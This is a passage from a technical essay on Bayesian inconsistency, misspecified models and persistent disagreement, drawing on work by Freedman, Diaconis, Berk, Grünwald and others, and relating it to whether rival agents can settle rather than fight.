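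If Bayesians may do without countable additivity, Elga's reply refutes the claim that they can't be modest. But *Deceptive Credences* (2020) disputes that the resulting attitude is modesty, arguing that the proposals of Elga and of Nielsen and Stewart support deceptive opinions. Finite additivity permits strange expectations. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to each of two accounts of how someone chose a whole number. On the first, the number is n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and on the second, every particular number has probability 0. Whatever the number turns out to be, learning it will make the agent certain of the first account, because only that account gave the number a positive probability. The agent therefore knows beforehand that if the second account is true, the evidence will make it certain of a falsehood.

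This modesty creates a problem for the argument about war, because without countable additivity the agent also loses the general guarantee that its opinions will merge with a rival's.

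## Freedman's and Diaconis's inconsistent Bayesians

When each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, as with a die, an agent can learn any truth in the support of its prior. Diaconis and Freedman (1990) also proved, in *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*, that if several agents all put enough prior probability on every reasonable set of parameters, their posteriors concentrate near the observed frequencies on every sequence of observations. But when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, an agent can become certain of a falsehood even if its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

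### Probability all around the truth

In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963), David Freedman studied agents who observe whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … drawn from an unknown distribution. In one example, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, which is the distribution of the number of tosses needed to get a first head from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, where a neighbourhood contains every distribution that gives nearly the same probabilities to the numbers up to some limit. Yet with probability 1 under the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4.

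He also proved that if the true distribution has infinitely many possible values, then for every false distribution there is a prior of this kind that leads to it.

A simple prior shows how this can happen. It gives probability 1/2 to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4 and divides the rest among cut-off versions of the truth. Version k keeps the true proportions up to k and gives every larger number probability 0. Its weight is proportional to 2^(−2^k), which is 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. The versions approach the truth as k grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth contains some of them and has positive probability.

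A number x is 3^(x−2) times as probable under the truth as under the falsehood. The average observation is 4, so the evidence favours the truth by a factor of about 9 per observation. But this prior gives the truth probability 0, so the evidence can raise the probability only of the cut-off versions, and the first number above a version's limit permanently rules that version out. The table measures the two effects in bits, where one bit is a factor of 2.

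| Observations | Typical largest number | Evidence for the truth over the falsehood | Prior odds against the surviving versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 32 bits | about 1,000 bits |
| 100 | 18 | 317 bits | about 260,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 26 | 3,170 bits | about 67 million bits |

The evidence grows in proportion to the number of observations, but the odds against the surviving versions grow faster than the square of that number, so the agent becomes certain of the falsehood. The same thing would happen without the zeros if the versions' probabilities fell extremely fast beyond k.

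Freedman explains that the data at any stage concern only finitely many numbers, while the agent must draw conclusions about all of them. A prior with "a serious prejudice about the shape of the tails" then leads to inconsistency. The prior in the example also violates Schwartz's condition on KL divergence. Every cut-off version rules out numbers that will eventually appear, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, however closely it matches the truth on small numbers.

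Suppose A has this prior and B has one that does learn the truth. Both priors can have full support, meaning that they give positive probability to every neighbourhood of every distribution. For A's prior, this can be done by adding other distributions with finite limits and equally tiny weights. After enough shared observations, A gives probability 3/4 to the next number being 1 and B gives it 1/4, and further evidence only makes each side more certain of its estimate. If a war depends on that number and A wins on a 1, the gap of 1/2 between their probabilities exceeds the 0.4 needed to rule out a settlement.

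When there are uncountably many hypotheses, full support is too weak as a precise version of premise 4 (that the agents entertain the truth), although it looks like the natural one.

### What is typical

In 1965 Freedman proved that such failures are typical in a topological sense. As Diaconis and Freedman state the theorem, the pairs of parameter and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a set of the *first category*, also called a meagre set. This means that countably many closed, nowhere dense sets cover it. A set is *nowhere dense* if every neighbourhood contains a smaller neighbourhood that contains no point of the set.

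The distributions that never produce a number above 10 are nowhere dense, since a slight change to any of them allows an 11. The same is true of any other limit, so the distributions with some finite limit form a set of the first category, although every neighbourhood contains some of them.

Doob's theorem still holds for the inconsistent priors. Freedman's 1963 paper includes a prior with full support that is consistent only at a first-category set of parameters. Schwartz, in *On Bayes Procedures*, describes Doob's exceptional set in this case as the complement of a set of the first category. The agent gives this set probability 0, even though it contains nearly all parameters in the topological sense.

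The 1965 theorem implies that two typical Bayesians are each certain that the other will fail to find the truth. The truths that one agent can learn form a first-category set, and a typical prior gives any particular first-category set probability 0. By Doob's theorem, each agent is also certain that it will find the truth itself. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* reached a similarly bleak conclusion by drawing priors at random, but it is a separate result with its own definition of "typical".

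As with Belot's argument, a topologically large set need not be probable, and agents don't pick their priors blindly from the space of all priors. But the theorem does establish that consistency isn't the default and requires a prior with some special structure.

### "Nobody would ever use a prior like that"

Freedman designed his 1963 priors to fail, and Bayesians reacted by pointing this out, according to Diaconis and Freedman. Diaconis and Freedman replied with priors that resemble ones in use.

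Many of these start from a *Dirichlet prior*, which has a base measure α that gives each number k a weight α_k. If n_k of the first n observations equal k, the agent's probability that the next one is k is

(α_k + n_k)/(‖α‖ + n),

where ‖α‖ is the sum of the weights. The observed frequencies gradually outweigh the base measure, and a Dirichlet prior on the whole numbers is consistent at every distribution.

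Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, showed that this can fail if the agent also gives positive probability to one specific distribution. Harold Jeffreys had recommended similar priors for testing hypotheses, which put some of the probability on a precise hypothesis and spread the rest over the alternatives.

For example, suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to a Dirichlet prior with α_k = 2^(−k) and 1/2 to a specific long-tailed distribution, under which an observation is at least k with probability 1/k. The true probability is 1/√k, so the true tail is even longer. A hundred observations will typically include a number around 20,000, to which the Dirichlet prior gave a probability below 2^(−20,000). The specific distribution is also wrong, but the log probability it gives the data is lower than the true distribution's by only about 0.44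 bits per observation, or 44 bits in all.

Bayes' rule compares the two components by how well they predicted the data, including the first time each huge number appeared, so the posterior probability of the specific distribution goes to 1. An agent with only the Dirichlet prior would have recovered from its bad predictions of those numbers and learned the truth. The agent with the mixed prior ends up giving probability 1/4 to the next number being above 3, when the true probability is 1/2. This error alone is too small to rule out a settlement.

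Mixing infinitely many Dirichlet priors can also produce inconsistency. Diaconis and Freedman report that such a mixture is consistent if the total weights ‖α‖ of its components have an upper bound. A Dirichlet prior with a large total weight responds slowly to data, and in the limit it behaves like certainty about a single distribution.

### Finding the centre of symmetric errors

The best-known example is an ordinary measurement problem. An instrument measures an unknown quantity θ repeatedly, giving X_i = θ + ε_i, where the errors ε_i are independent draws from an unknown distribution that is symmetric about 0. The statistician Siddhartha Dalal had proposed drawing a distribution from a Dirichlet prior and averaging it with its mirror image to get a symmetric error distribution. Diaconis and Freedman used a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavy tails, as the base measure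 of the Dirichlet prior, and gave θ a standard normal prior.

When no two measurements coincide and no two pairs have the same midpoint, the agent's estimate of θ is a weighted average of two others. One is the estimate it would make if the errors were known to follow the Cauchy distribution, and the other averages the midpoints of pairs of measurements. For some error distributions the Cauchy estimate dominates. The posterior density at θ is then roughly proportional to the product of the terms 1/[1 + (X_i − θ)²], so for large samples the posterior concentrates where

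H(θ) = E log[1 + (X − θ)²]

is lowest, with the average E taken under the true distribution.

Suppose the true θ is 0 and the errors are +2 or −2 with equal probability. H(0) is log 5, but H is lowest at √3 and −√3, where it is log 4. If both values appear equally often, the odds of each false centre against the true one grow by a factor of 5/4 per measurement, or about 5 billion after 100 measurements. If one value appears more often, each surplus appearance multiplies the odds by about 14 in favour of the false centre with the same sign.

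Diaconis and Freedman smooth these two values into humps and add a third, taller peak at the centre, which must be narrow enough to contain little of the probability. The resulting density is symmetric and infinitely differentiable, and has its unique maximum at the true centre. For large samples, the agent's estimate is close to some γ or to −γ, each with probability near 1/2, and it keeps switching between the two as more data arrive. The sample mean and median both converge to the true centre.

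The agent also makes bad forecasts. If it has settled near √3 and expects measurements to be symmetric about that point, it expects one near 5.5 for every one near −2, and one near 1.5 for every one near 2. When the humps are narrow, it gives a probability of about 1/2 to regions where almost no measurements fall.

Let A be this agent, and let B have the same prior except that the base measure is normal. For B, H(θ) is θ² plus a constant, up to scale, so it is lowest at the true centre, and B learns the truth. Both agents can approximate every centre and every symmetric error distribution arbitrarily closely, and both see the same measurements. They differ only in the shape of the base measure, and perhaps neither holds a firm opinion about that shape. Yet their forecasts remain about 1/2 apart on some events, which is again enough to rule out a settlement.

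Diaconis and Freedman argue that A's prior gives a consistent estimate if the error density is *strongly unimodal*, which means roughly that it has a single well-behaved peak. Critics objected that the three-peaked density isn't in the support of the Dirichlet prior, because distributions drawn from that prior are always discrete. Diaconis and Freedman answer that the density is in the support, because the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of it. They add that the prior gives every particular distribution probability 0, so after a failure one can always find some property that sets the troublesome distribution apart.

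These results are about infinite samples. Diaconis and Freedman expected the same oscillation in large finite samples when there are many unknown quantities, but they had not proved it.

### Priors that keep the tails separate

Freedman also found priors that avoid the problem. We can generate random probabilities for the whole numbers by breaking up a stick of length 1. The first piece is a random fraction S₁ of the stick, and its length is the probability of the number 1. The second is a random fraction S₂ of what remains, and its length is the probability of the number 2, and so on. If the fractions are independent, the prior is *tail-free*. Dirichlet priors on the whole numbers are a special case.

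Because the fractions are independent, the agent can learn each one separately, as if it were the bias of a separate coin. To learn S₃, it looks only at the observations that are at least 3 and counts how many are exactly 3. Strange values in the tail therefore can't distort its opinion about small numbers the way they did in Freedman's first example. Suppose the prior for each fraction is uniform between 0 and 1, and 25 of the first 100 observations are 1s. The agent's probability that the next number is 1 is then 26/102, or about 0.255, whatever the other 75 numbers were.

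An agent can use such a prior and still hold almost any joint opinion about the probabilities of the first million numbers, as long as it breaks the rest of the stick independently. The remaining fractions must each have a positive chance of falling in any interval between 0 and 1, and their expected values must add up to infinity. Any prior therefore has consistent priors arbitrarily close to it, even though consistency typically fails. Fabius's *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates* (1964) extended most of Freedman's results to distributions on the interval from 0 to 1.

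This remedy has limits. In the location problem, the Dirichlet prior is consistent for the errors alone but became inconsistent when Dalal's construction combined it with an unknown centre. Diaconis and Freedman report that Hani Doss found roughly the same behaviour with other tail-free priors.

Diaconis and Freedman recommend a "what if" method for agents unsure of their priors. The agent invents data, computes the resulting posterior, and considers whether it would accept that opinion. Invented data from the three-peaked density would reveal the problem with the Cauchy base. The agent can find informative cases by looking for data that are far more probable under some parameter value than under its own prior, since a slight change in the prior can then change the posterior greatly.

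An agent may have no reason to change its prior for the sake of consistency. According to Diaconis and Freedman, statisticians generally agree that someone with a sharp prior opinion should use it, and that inconsistency on a set with prior probability 0 is then an irrelevant nuisance. Their warning is for people who choose the details of a prior for mathematical convenience. In *Wasserman on Wasserman*, Wasserman (2013) thinks that Freedman's 1965 theorem still has no adequate answer. He is happy to use Bayesian procedures for their good frequentist properties, but he calls this "frequentist inference in Bayesian clothing".

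What we call the method doesn't matter for the argument about war. Two agents that both want to be right, whatever the truth turns out to be, have a reason to choose consistent priors, and they would then come to agree. Their reason is a concern for reliability, which the axioms of probability don't require.

### Wrong beliefs with accurate forecasts

Inconsistency is sometimes harmless. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998) has a theorem about subjects who each give a yes-or-no response. An infinite string of bits describes each subject, and the probability of a yes is a function f of that string. At stage n there are 2^n subjects, one for each pattern of the first n bits. Under theory k, which has prior weight w_k, only the first k bits matter, and each of their 2^k patterns has its own probability of a yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

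This prior is consistent at every f except possibly the constant function 1/2, under which each response is like a fair coin toss. Consistency there depends on the total weight of theories n and above. If this weight is below 2^(−n(1/2+δ)) for some positive δ and all large n, the prior is consistent. If it is above 2^(−n(1/2−δ)) for some positive δ and infinitely many n, the prior is inconsistent.

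The threshold depends on how the simplest theory compares with the most complex ones. Theories n and above give each subject a separate unknown probability, so they predict each response with probability 1/2, exactly as the truth does. Theory 0 has a single unknown probability and spreads its prior over wrong values, so it gives a typical sample a probability lower by a factor of about 2^(n/2). With n = 20, there are about a million subjects and this factor is about 1,000. If w_k = 1/((k+1)(k+2)), theories 20 and above have a total prior weight of 1/21, and after a typical sample the agent favours them over theory 0 by about 60 to 1.

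The agent ends up certain that the subjects differ wildly, although they are all alike. But it has almost no idea which way a new subject will differ, so its forecast for that subject approaches 1/2, which is correct. An agent who knew the truth would also forecast 1/2, so the two could settle a dispute about the next response.

A counterexample by Andrew Barron has the same feature. The observations are uniform between 0 and 1. Half of the prior weight is on a smooth family of densities that includes the uniform one, and the rest is on jagged densities like the one in the previous section. Each jagged density is 2 on half of 2N² equal strips and 0 on the others. The total weight for each N is proportional to 1/N².

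For any n data points, a few jagged densities equal 2 at every one of them, so their likelihood is 2^n times that of the true density. About one in 2^n of the jagged densities with large N fits this well, so the two factors cancel, and the jagged half keeps an average likelihood of order 1/n relative to the truth. The smooth half of the prior puts so little weight near the uniform density that its average relative likelihood falls below a multiple of e^(−2√n) infinitely often. Whenever that happens, the jagged half gets nearly all of the posterior probability.

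Unlike Freedman's first example, Barron's prior satisfies Schwartz's condition on KL divergence. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, describe it as the only known example of such a prior being inconsistent in Hellinger distance. They also show that, within the model, it is inconsistent only at the uniform density. They then ask what conditions are necessary for any such inconsistency.

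Let R_n(f) be the likelihood of a density f divided by that of the truth after n observations. Bariletto and Walker consider models in which the posterior eventually gives almost no probability to densities with R_n(f) above e^(βn), for some fixed β. If the condition on KL divergence holds and the posterior is still inconsistent, then with positive probability it must, infinitely often, give substantial probability to densities that fit the data exponentially better than the truth. There must also be a rate γ such that, infinitely often, the prior probability of the densities with R_n(f) near e^(γn) is near e^(−γn). In Barron's example γ is log 2. Bariletto and Walker conclude that only someone who knew the true density could design a prior to match it so exactly, and that this kind of inconsistency should therefore not be a practical concern.

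The regression theorem suggests that this is too optimistic. Theory 0 gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the constant function 1/2. The calculation is much the same if subjects arrive at random, as Bariletto and Walker's setting requires. Nobody had to know the truth to design that prior. It matches the constant function 1/2 because uniform probabilities average to 1/2, and a treatment with no effect could easily produce such data.

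More reassuringly, they point out that failures like those Diaconis and Freedman found arise where the condition on KL divergence does not hold. When it does hold and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the ratio of the data's probability under the true distribution to its probability under the agent's forecasts grows more slowly than any exponential. If the forecasts stayed a fixed distance from the truth in a fixed share of rounds, that ratio would grow exponentially. So the agent's forecasts of the next observation are accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds, even if its posterior never settles on the truth.

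So two agents who both meet the condition will nearly always agree closely enough about the next observation to reach a settlement. But they can't verify from their data that they meet it. In Freedman's example, whether the condition holds depends on how their priors treat numbers larger than any they have seen.

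## What happens when every hypothesis is wrong

Premise 4 requires the truth to be among the hypotheses that the agents entertain. A model is *misspecified* if none of its hypotheses is the process that generates the data, and Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, observes that a statistician's model almost never represents that process exactly. More data gradually reduces the influence of a poor prior over a set of hypotheses that includes the truth, but it generally can't make up for the truth's absence from the set.

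### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that even when all of an agent's hypotheses are wrong, its posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on those with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

The proof is short if there are finitely many hypotheses and the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Let K(θ) be the KL divergence of hypothesis θ from the truth. After n observations, the log posterior odds of θ against θ′ are the log prior odds plus n log-likelihood ratios. By the law of large numbers, the average of those ratios converges to K(θ′) − K(θ) with probability 1 under the true distribution. So if θ is closer to the truth than θ′, the odds in its favour grow exponentially.

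With a continuum of hypotheses, the averages must converge for all of them together, because otherwise some bad hypothesis might happen to fit well however much data there is. In *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) ensure this by assuming that the set of parameters is closed and bounded, the densities vary continuously with the parameter, and their ratios to the true density are not too extreme. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) extended Berk's result to models with infinitely many unknown quantities, under conditions on the size of the model and the prior.

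The agent becomes as certain of the closest hypothesis as it would have become of the truth. According to Jewson, the width of its posterior no longer matches how much its estimate would vary from sample to sample, so its stated uncertainty is unreliable.

### Two models of a fair coin

Suppose a coin is fair, but A considers only biases of 0.2 and 0.6, and B considers only 0.4 and 0.9. Each starts with even odds between its two biases. The KL divergence of a bias θ from a fair coin is −½ log(4θ(1 − θ)) nats, where log is the natural logarithm.

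| Agent | Closer hypothesis | Other hypothesis | Odds on the closer one after 10 heads and 10 tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 (0.020 nats) | 0.2 (0.223 nats) | 58 to 1 |
| B | 0.4 (0.020 nats) | 0.9 (0.511 nats) | about 18,000 to 1 |

A becomes certain that the bias is 0.6 and B that it is 0.4, so the gap between their forecasts of the next toss approaches 0.2 and stays there. If fighting costs the two sides a combined 0.4 of the prize's value, they can still settle. But the disagreement grows when the outcome depends on several tosses. If A wins when most of the next seven tosses land heads, and B wins otherwise, each side puts its own chance of winning at 0.71. Those chances add up to 1.42, and because the excess over 1 is larger than the 0.4 cost of fighting, no split is acceptable to both.

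A and B have no hypothesis in common, so this example violates premise 3 as well as premise 4. We can violate premise 4 alone by having both agents consider biases of 0.4 and 0.6, with A initially giving 0.6 a probability of 0.5 and B giving it 0.9. Their measures are then absolutely continuous with respect to each other, and both agents are certain that their opinions will merge. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so each agent's odds depend only on its starting odds and the number of heads minus the number of tails.

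| Heads minus tails | A: bias is 0.6 | B: bias is 0.6 | d_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.99997 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| −3 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| −20 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 | 0.0024 |

As with the fair coin in the first section, the numbers of heads and tails are equal infinitely often with probability 1, and d_n returns to 0.4 each time. Esponda and Pouzo give a similar example, which they credit to Berk, in which the posterior swings forever between near certainty of one bias and near certainty of the other. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't rule this out, because both agents give probability 0 to a long-run frequency of 1/2.

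The disagreements become rare. After 10,000 tosses the probability that d_n exceeds 0.1 is about 6 per cent, and after a million it is about 0.6 per cent. Late in the sequence, both agents are nearly certain of the same wrong bias most of the time. The example also depends on an exact tie between the two hypotheses. If the coin's bias were 0.51, the evidence would eventually favour 0.6, and the agents' opinions would merge there. The first example doesn't need a tie, since A and B would still settle on 0.6 and 0.4.

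Even a rare disagreement can lead to a fight if it occurs when the agents must decide what to do. Suppose that tails lead by three at that point, and that B will win if most of the next 101 tosses land heads. A then gives itself a 0.76 chance of winning and B gives itself 0.72, so they would fight.

### Observations that depend on the past

Berk's theorem assumes independent observations, but observations of wars and rivals are seldom independent. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) replaces that assumption with a weaker one, that the log-likelihood ratio of the truth to each hypothesis, divided by the number of observations, converges to a limit, called the hypothesis's *divergence rate*. Under further conditions, the posterior probability of a set of hypotheses goes to zero if the lowest divergence rate in the set is above the lowest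 in the whole model.

His example is the "even process", a random sequence of 0s and 1s in which every unbroken block of 1s has even length. The agent considers every process in which the next symbol depends only on some fixed number of previous ones. All of these hypotheses are wrong, because a block of 1s can be longer than any fixed memory, and the remembered symbols then don't show whether the block's length so far is odd or even. But longer memories bring the divergence rate arbitrarily close to 0. With a suitable prior, the posterior moves towards ever longer memories, and the agent predicts well even though none of its hypotheses is true.

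But whether a prior is suitable depends on the data. Shalizi describes hypotheses under which the observations so far repeat forever. They fit the past perfectly and usually fail immediately, but new ones always replace them, so a prior that gives them too much weight can keep the posterior from converging. His conditions therefore concern the prior and the true process together. He doubts that conditions on the prior alone could guarantee convergence under misspecification, at least with his techniques.

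Shalizi also gives an upper bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's forecast of the next observation and the best possible forecast. The bound is the lowest divergence rate in the model. He states it for every sufficiently late forecast, but in some cases it holds only on average. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 per cent of the time after a head and half the time after a tail. An agent that considers only independent tosses settles on a probability of heads of about 0.98, which has a divergence rate of about 0.03 nats. After every tail, the agent still forecasts heads with probability 0.98 when the true probability is 0.5, and the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.4, well above the bound. Only 2 per cent of tosses are tails, so the average distance remains small.

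This average bound is a weaker substitute for premise 4. Total variation distance is never larger than Hellinger distance, so if each agent's lowest divergence rate is at most 0.04 nats, each agent's typical error is at most √0.04, or 0.2, and any two agents' forecasts of the next observation typically differ by at most 0.4. Agents whose models are all slightly wrong can therefore usually settle a dispute about the near future.

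### When the closest hypothesis loses

Berk's theorem doesn't establish how soon an agent will come to favour the closest hypothesis. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with an agent that considers only two biases for a coin, 0.2 and 0.8. If the true bias is 0.8, the 0.2 hypothesis is level or ahead after 50 tosses in fewer than one case in 10,000. If the true bias is 0.6, this happens in about one case in ten, although 0.8 is still the closer hypothesis. When an agent considers many bad hypotheses, one or another of them may stay ahead of the closest one for a long time.

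Their main experiments concern linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measured quantities (covariates). Only the first four covariates matter, each with a weight of 0.1. The agent spreads its prior over models that use the first p covariates, for every p up to 50. All these models assume that the random noise in the outcome has the same variance at every data point. In the runs that violate this assumption, each point independently has a 50% chance of being "easy", meaning that the outcome and all the covariates are exactly 0, with no noise. The other points have twice the usual noise variance, which keeps the average noise variance the same as in the runs where the assumption is true.

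The easy points lie exactly on the line that the agent should find, and the best hypothesis in the model is the same in both kinds of run. Standard Bayesian inference did very well when the assumption was true, but when it was false, the posterior favoured models with too many covariates and the agent was overconfident about its predictions. Over the first 100 observations, the agent's average squared error was then about three times that of the best hypothesis. These results are averages over 30 runs.

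The agent eventually recovered, but took much longer when the largest model had 100 covariates instead of 50. The extra models made almost no difference when the assumption was true. Two agents with the same best hypothesis and the same data could therefore disagree for a long time because one considers more irrelevant covariates. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that the agent would never recover with infinitely many covariates. Their simulations suggest this but don't prove it, though Grünwald and Langford had proved a similar result in a more artificial classification problem.

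The failure arises because a mixture of wrong hypotheses can have a better logarithmic score, the measure by which Bayes' rule weights hypotheses, than any one of them. For example, an even mixture of the hypotheses that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 and 0.6 gives the correct probability for a fair coin. In the regression, mixtures of complex models had good logarithmic scores but estimated the outcome poorly.

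Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1, called the *learning rate*, so that each observation changes the posterior less. It chooses the rate by testing how well different rates would have predicted the data so far. In their experiments, it did much better than standard inference when the noise assumption was false and hardly worse when it was true. They call their experimental design "evilly chosen" and say that whether standard inference fails this way on real data needs further study.

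### Learners with different wrong models

Economists have studied agents who misread evidence in different ways. Suppose that A's army is stronger than B's, and that both sides see a daily public report that favours A 60 per cent of the time. A knows that the reports favour the stronger side 60 per cent of the time. B thinks they are slanted towards A, and would favour A 90 per cent of the time if A were stronger and 50 per cent if B were. Both start with even odds on who is stronger, and both treat a report that favours A as evidence that A is stronger.

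Under B's model, the observed 60 per cent is much closer to 50 (0.020 nats) than to 90 (0.311 nats), so B becomes certain that its own army is stronger. A becomes certain of the opposite. Both considered the true answer and saw the same reports, but B excluded the true relation between the reports and the armies' strength. If the stronger army is sure to win, the gap between their estimates approaches 1.

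Bohren and Hauser (2018), in *Social Learning with Model Misspecification*, give general conditions for such outcomes. People act one after another, and each may learn from a private signal, public signals and earlier people's actions. For each possible long-run outcome, Bohren and Hauser calculate whether an agent near it would be expected to move closer or further away, given how signals and actions really arise. They show that agents with sufficiently different models can become certain of different answers even though they observe one another's actions. They later published the work as *Learning With Heterogeneous Misspecified Models* (2021), where they call this "entrenched disagreement".

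They also prove that, in their setting with two possible answers, all agents learn the truth with probability 1 if their models are close enough to correct. If B had put the two percentages at 65 and 45, it would have correctly concluded that A was stronger. But Bohren and Hauser note that Frick, Iijima and Ishii found that when there are infinitely many possible answers, arbitrarily small errors in the model could lead to beliefs far from the truth.

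When agents' actions affect the data, even a single agent's beliefs can cycle. Action A may produce data best explained by a hypothesis under which action B is better, while B produces data best explained by a hypothesis under which A is better. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) credits the economist Yaw Nyarko with first identifying such cycles.

### Checking and enlarging the model

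Most of these agents never ask whether their model is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that the work they review assumes this, although real agents often know that their models are approximations. A capable agent could notice that its model fits the data poorly and add hypotheses.

Conditioning won't prompt the agent to do so, because Bayes' rule only compares its hypotheses with one another. The agent must separately check whether the data are improbable under all of them. This is easy in the first coin example. After 1,000 tosses, A is certain that the bias is 0.6, so it should have seen about 600 heads. If it has seen only 500, the probability of so few under that bias is below one in a billion. Suppose A then adds the fair coin, with prior odds of only one in a million. The tosses it has already seen raise those odds to about 700 to 1 in favour. If B does the same, both will forecast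 the next toss correctly.

But a check detects only the kind of misfit it is designed to find. In the regression experiments, comparing the overall noise level with the model's estimate would reveal no problem, while a simple plot would show that half the points are exactly 0. Grünwald and van Ommen found the same problems, on a smaller scale, when the easy points varied slightly, which would make those points harder to spot. They suggest that SafeBayes can also serve as a loose check on the model, since it chooses a rate far below 1 only when the posterior is failing to concentrate, although a low rate does not identify the missing hypothesis. Jewson describes another check, *sensitivity analysis*, which means repeating the analysis with slightly different models to see whether the conclusions change.

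An agent that detects that its hypotheses fit the data poorly can still change them in the wrong way. The regression agent needed hypotheses in which the noise varies, but giving it 50 more covariates made its predictions worse.

Two agents can also repair their models differently. Suppose both assumed that a coin's bias never changes, and it then landed heads in 80 per cent of the first 500 tosses and 20 per cent of the next 500. A concludes that the bias has changed for good, while B concludes that it alternates every 500 tosses. Both models fit the past equally well, but A gives heads on toss 1,001 a probability of 0.2 and B gives it 0.8. If that toss decides the war and B wins on heads, no settlement is possible. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which hypothesis an agent should add. A universal prior would include both from the start, but no computable agent can have one.

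Some agents may change how they learn instead of adding hypotheses. Jewson reviews methods that replace the log-likelihood with another measure of fit. Many of these methods would find the same parameters if the model were correct, but they find different ones when it is wrong. For example, suppose two agents each estimate the centre of a distribution that they assume is symmetric. One minimizes squared errors, which gives the mean, while the other minimizes absolute errors, which gives the median. If the data are waiting times that actually follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours, the first agent settles on 10 hours and the second on 6.9.

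Greater ability helps if it is large compared with the problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) studies agents with limited memory trying to learn which of many states the world is in. When memory is ample for the number of states, agents with different priors almost always end up agreeing. When it isn't, they may concentrate on different states and keep disagreeing, even if they differ only in ability. More sophisticated agents can also be more vulnerable to systematically misreading evidence, according to work on misinformation cited in *Contagious Misinterpretations* (2026).

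Agents willing to disclose their models could exchange hypotheses. Suppose A and B each give the other's account of the changing coin a probability of 0.1. Premise 3 then holds, and if either account is true, a few more tosses will usually bring their forecasts close enough for a settlement. But if the coin has become fair, both accounts are wrong and fit the new tosses equally badly. Whenever the numbers of heads and tails since toss 1,000 are equal, the agents return to forecasts of 0.26 and 0.74, which are too far apart for a settlement. This continues until another check leads them to add the right hypothesis.

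## Shared, private and ambiguous evidence

Two agents who allow for the truth can still disagree forever if their shared evidence doesn't settle the question, or if each has evidence that the other lacks. Premise 2 excludes both situations by requiring shared evidence that bears on their dispute.

### When the same reports fit either answer

In the previous section, B misread the daily reports about the two armies because it had ruled out the true relation between the reports and the armies' strength. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies agents who rule out nothing but are unsure how reliable their shared signals are.

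Suppose that a share p of the reports favours A in the long run. The share depends on which army is stronger, but neither side knows exactly how. Let f_A be an agent's probability density for p if A's army is stronger, and f_B its density if B's is. After n reports, k of which favour A, Bayes' rule compares the average of p^k(1−p)^(n−k) under f_A with its average under f_B. As n grows, both averages come to depend only on values of p near the observed share ρ. The agent's odds that A is stronger therefore approach

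prior odds × f_A(ρ)/f_B(ρ).

If an agent knew exactly how reliable the reports were, its odds would change with every report and go to infinity or to zero. If the agent is uncertain about the reliability, and its densities for it are positive and finite everywhere, even an infinite series of reports multiplies the odds by only a finite factor.

These numbers fit Acemoglu and colleagues' main example. A and B both start with even odds on which side is stronger. A assigns a probability of 0.99 to between 69 and 71 per cent of the reports favouring the stronger side, and B assigns the same probability to a range of 74 to 76 per cent. Each assigns the remaining 0.01 to the reports being useless, in which case any share is equally likely whichever side is stronger. They then find that 70 per cent of the reports favour A.

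| Reports seen | A's probability that A is stronger | B's probability that A is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.9996 | 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.9997 | 0.53 |
| In the limit | 0.9998 | 0.50 |

After 100 reports, B can still attribute the shortfall from 75 per cent to chance. After 2,000 it can't, so it concludes that the reports are useless and returns to even odds. If the stronger army is sure to win, the two sides could easily settle after 100 reports, but after 2,000 the gap of 0.47 rules out a settlement. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a long period of near agreement always occurs if the agents' uncertainty about the signals is small enough and they would agree in the limit without that uncertainty.

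Both sides can foresee the disagreement. Before the first report, A is about 99 per cent sure that it will learn which army is stronger and that B will not, while B expects the reverse.

The agents keep disagreeing whenever their limiting odds differ. If they have the same densities but different priors, the ratio between their odds never changes. Starting odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 stay a factor of 4 apart, which hardly matters if the reports are strong evidence but matters a lot if they are weak. If the densities differ too, the limiting odds are equal only by coincidence.

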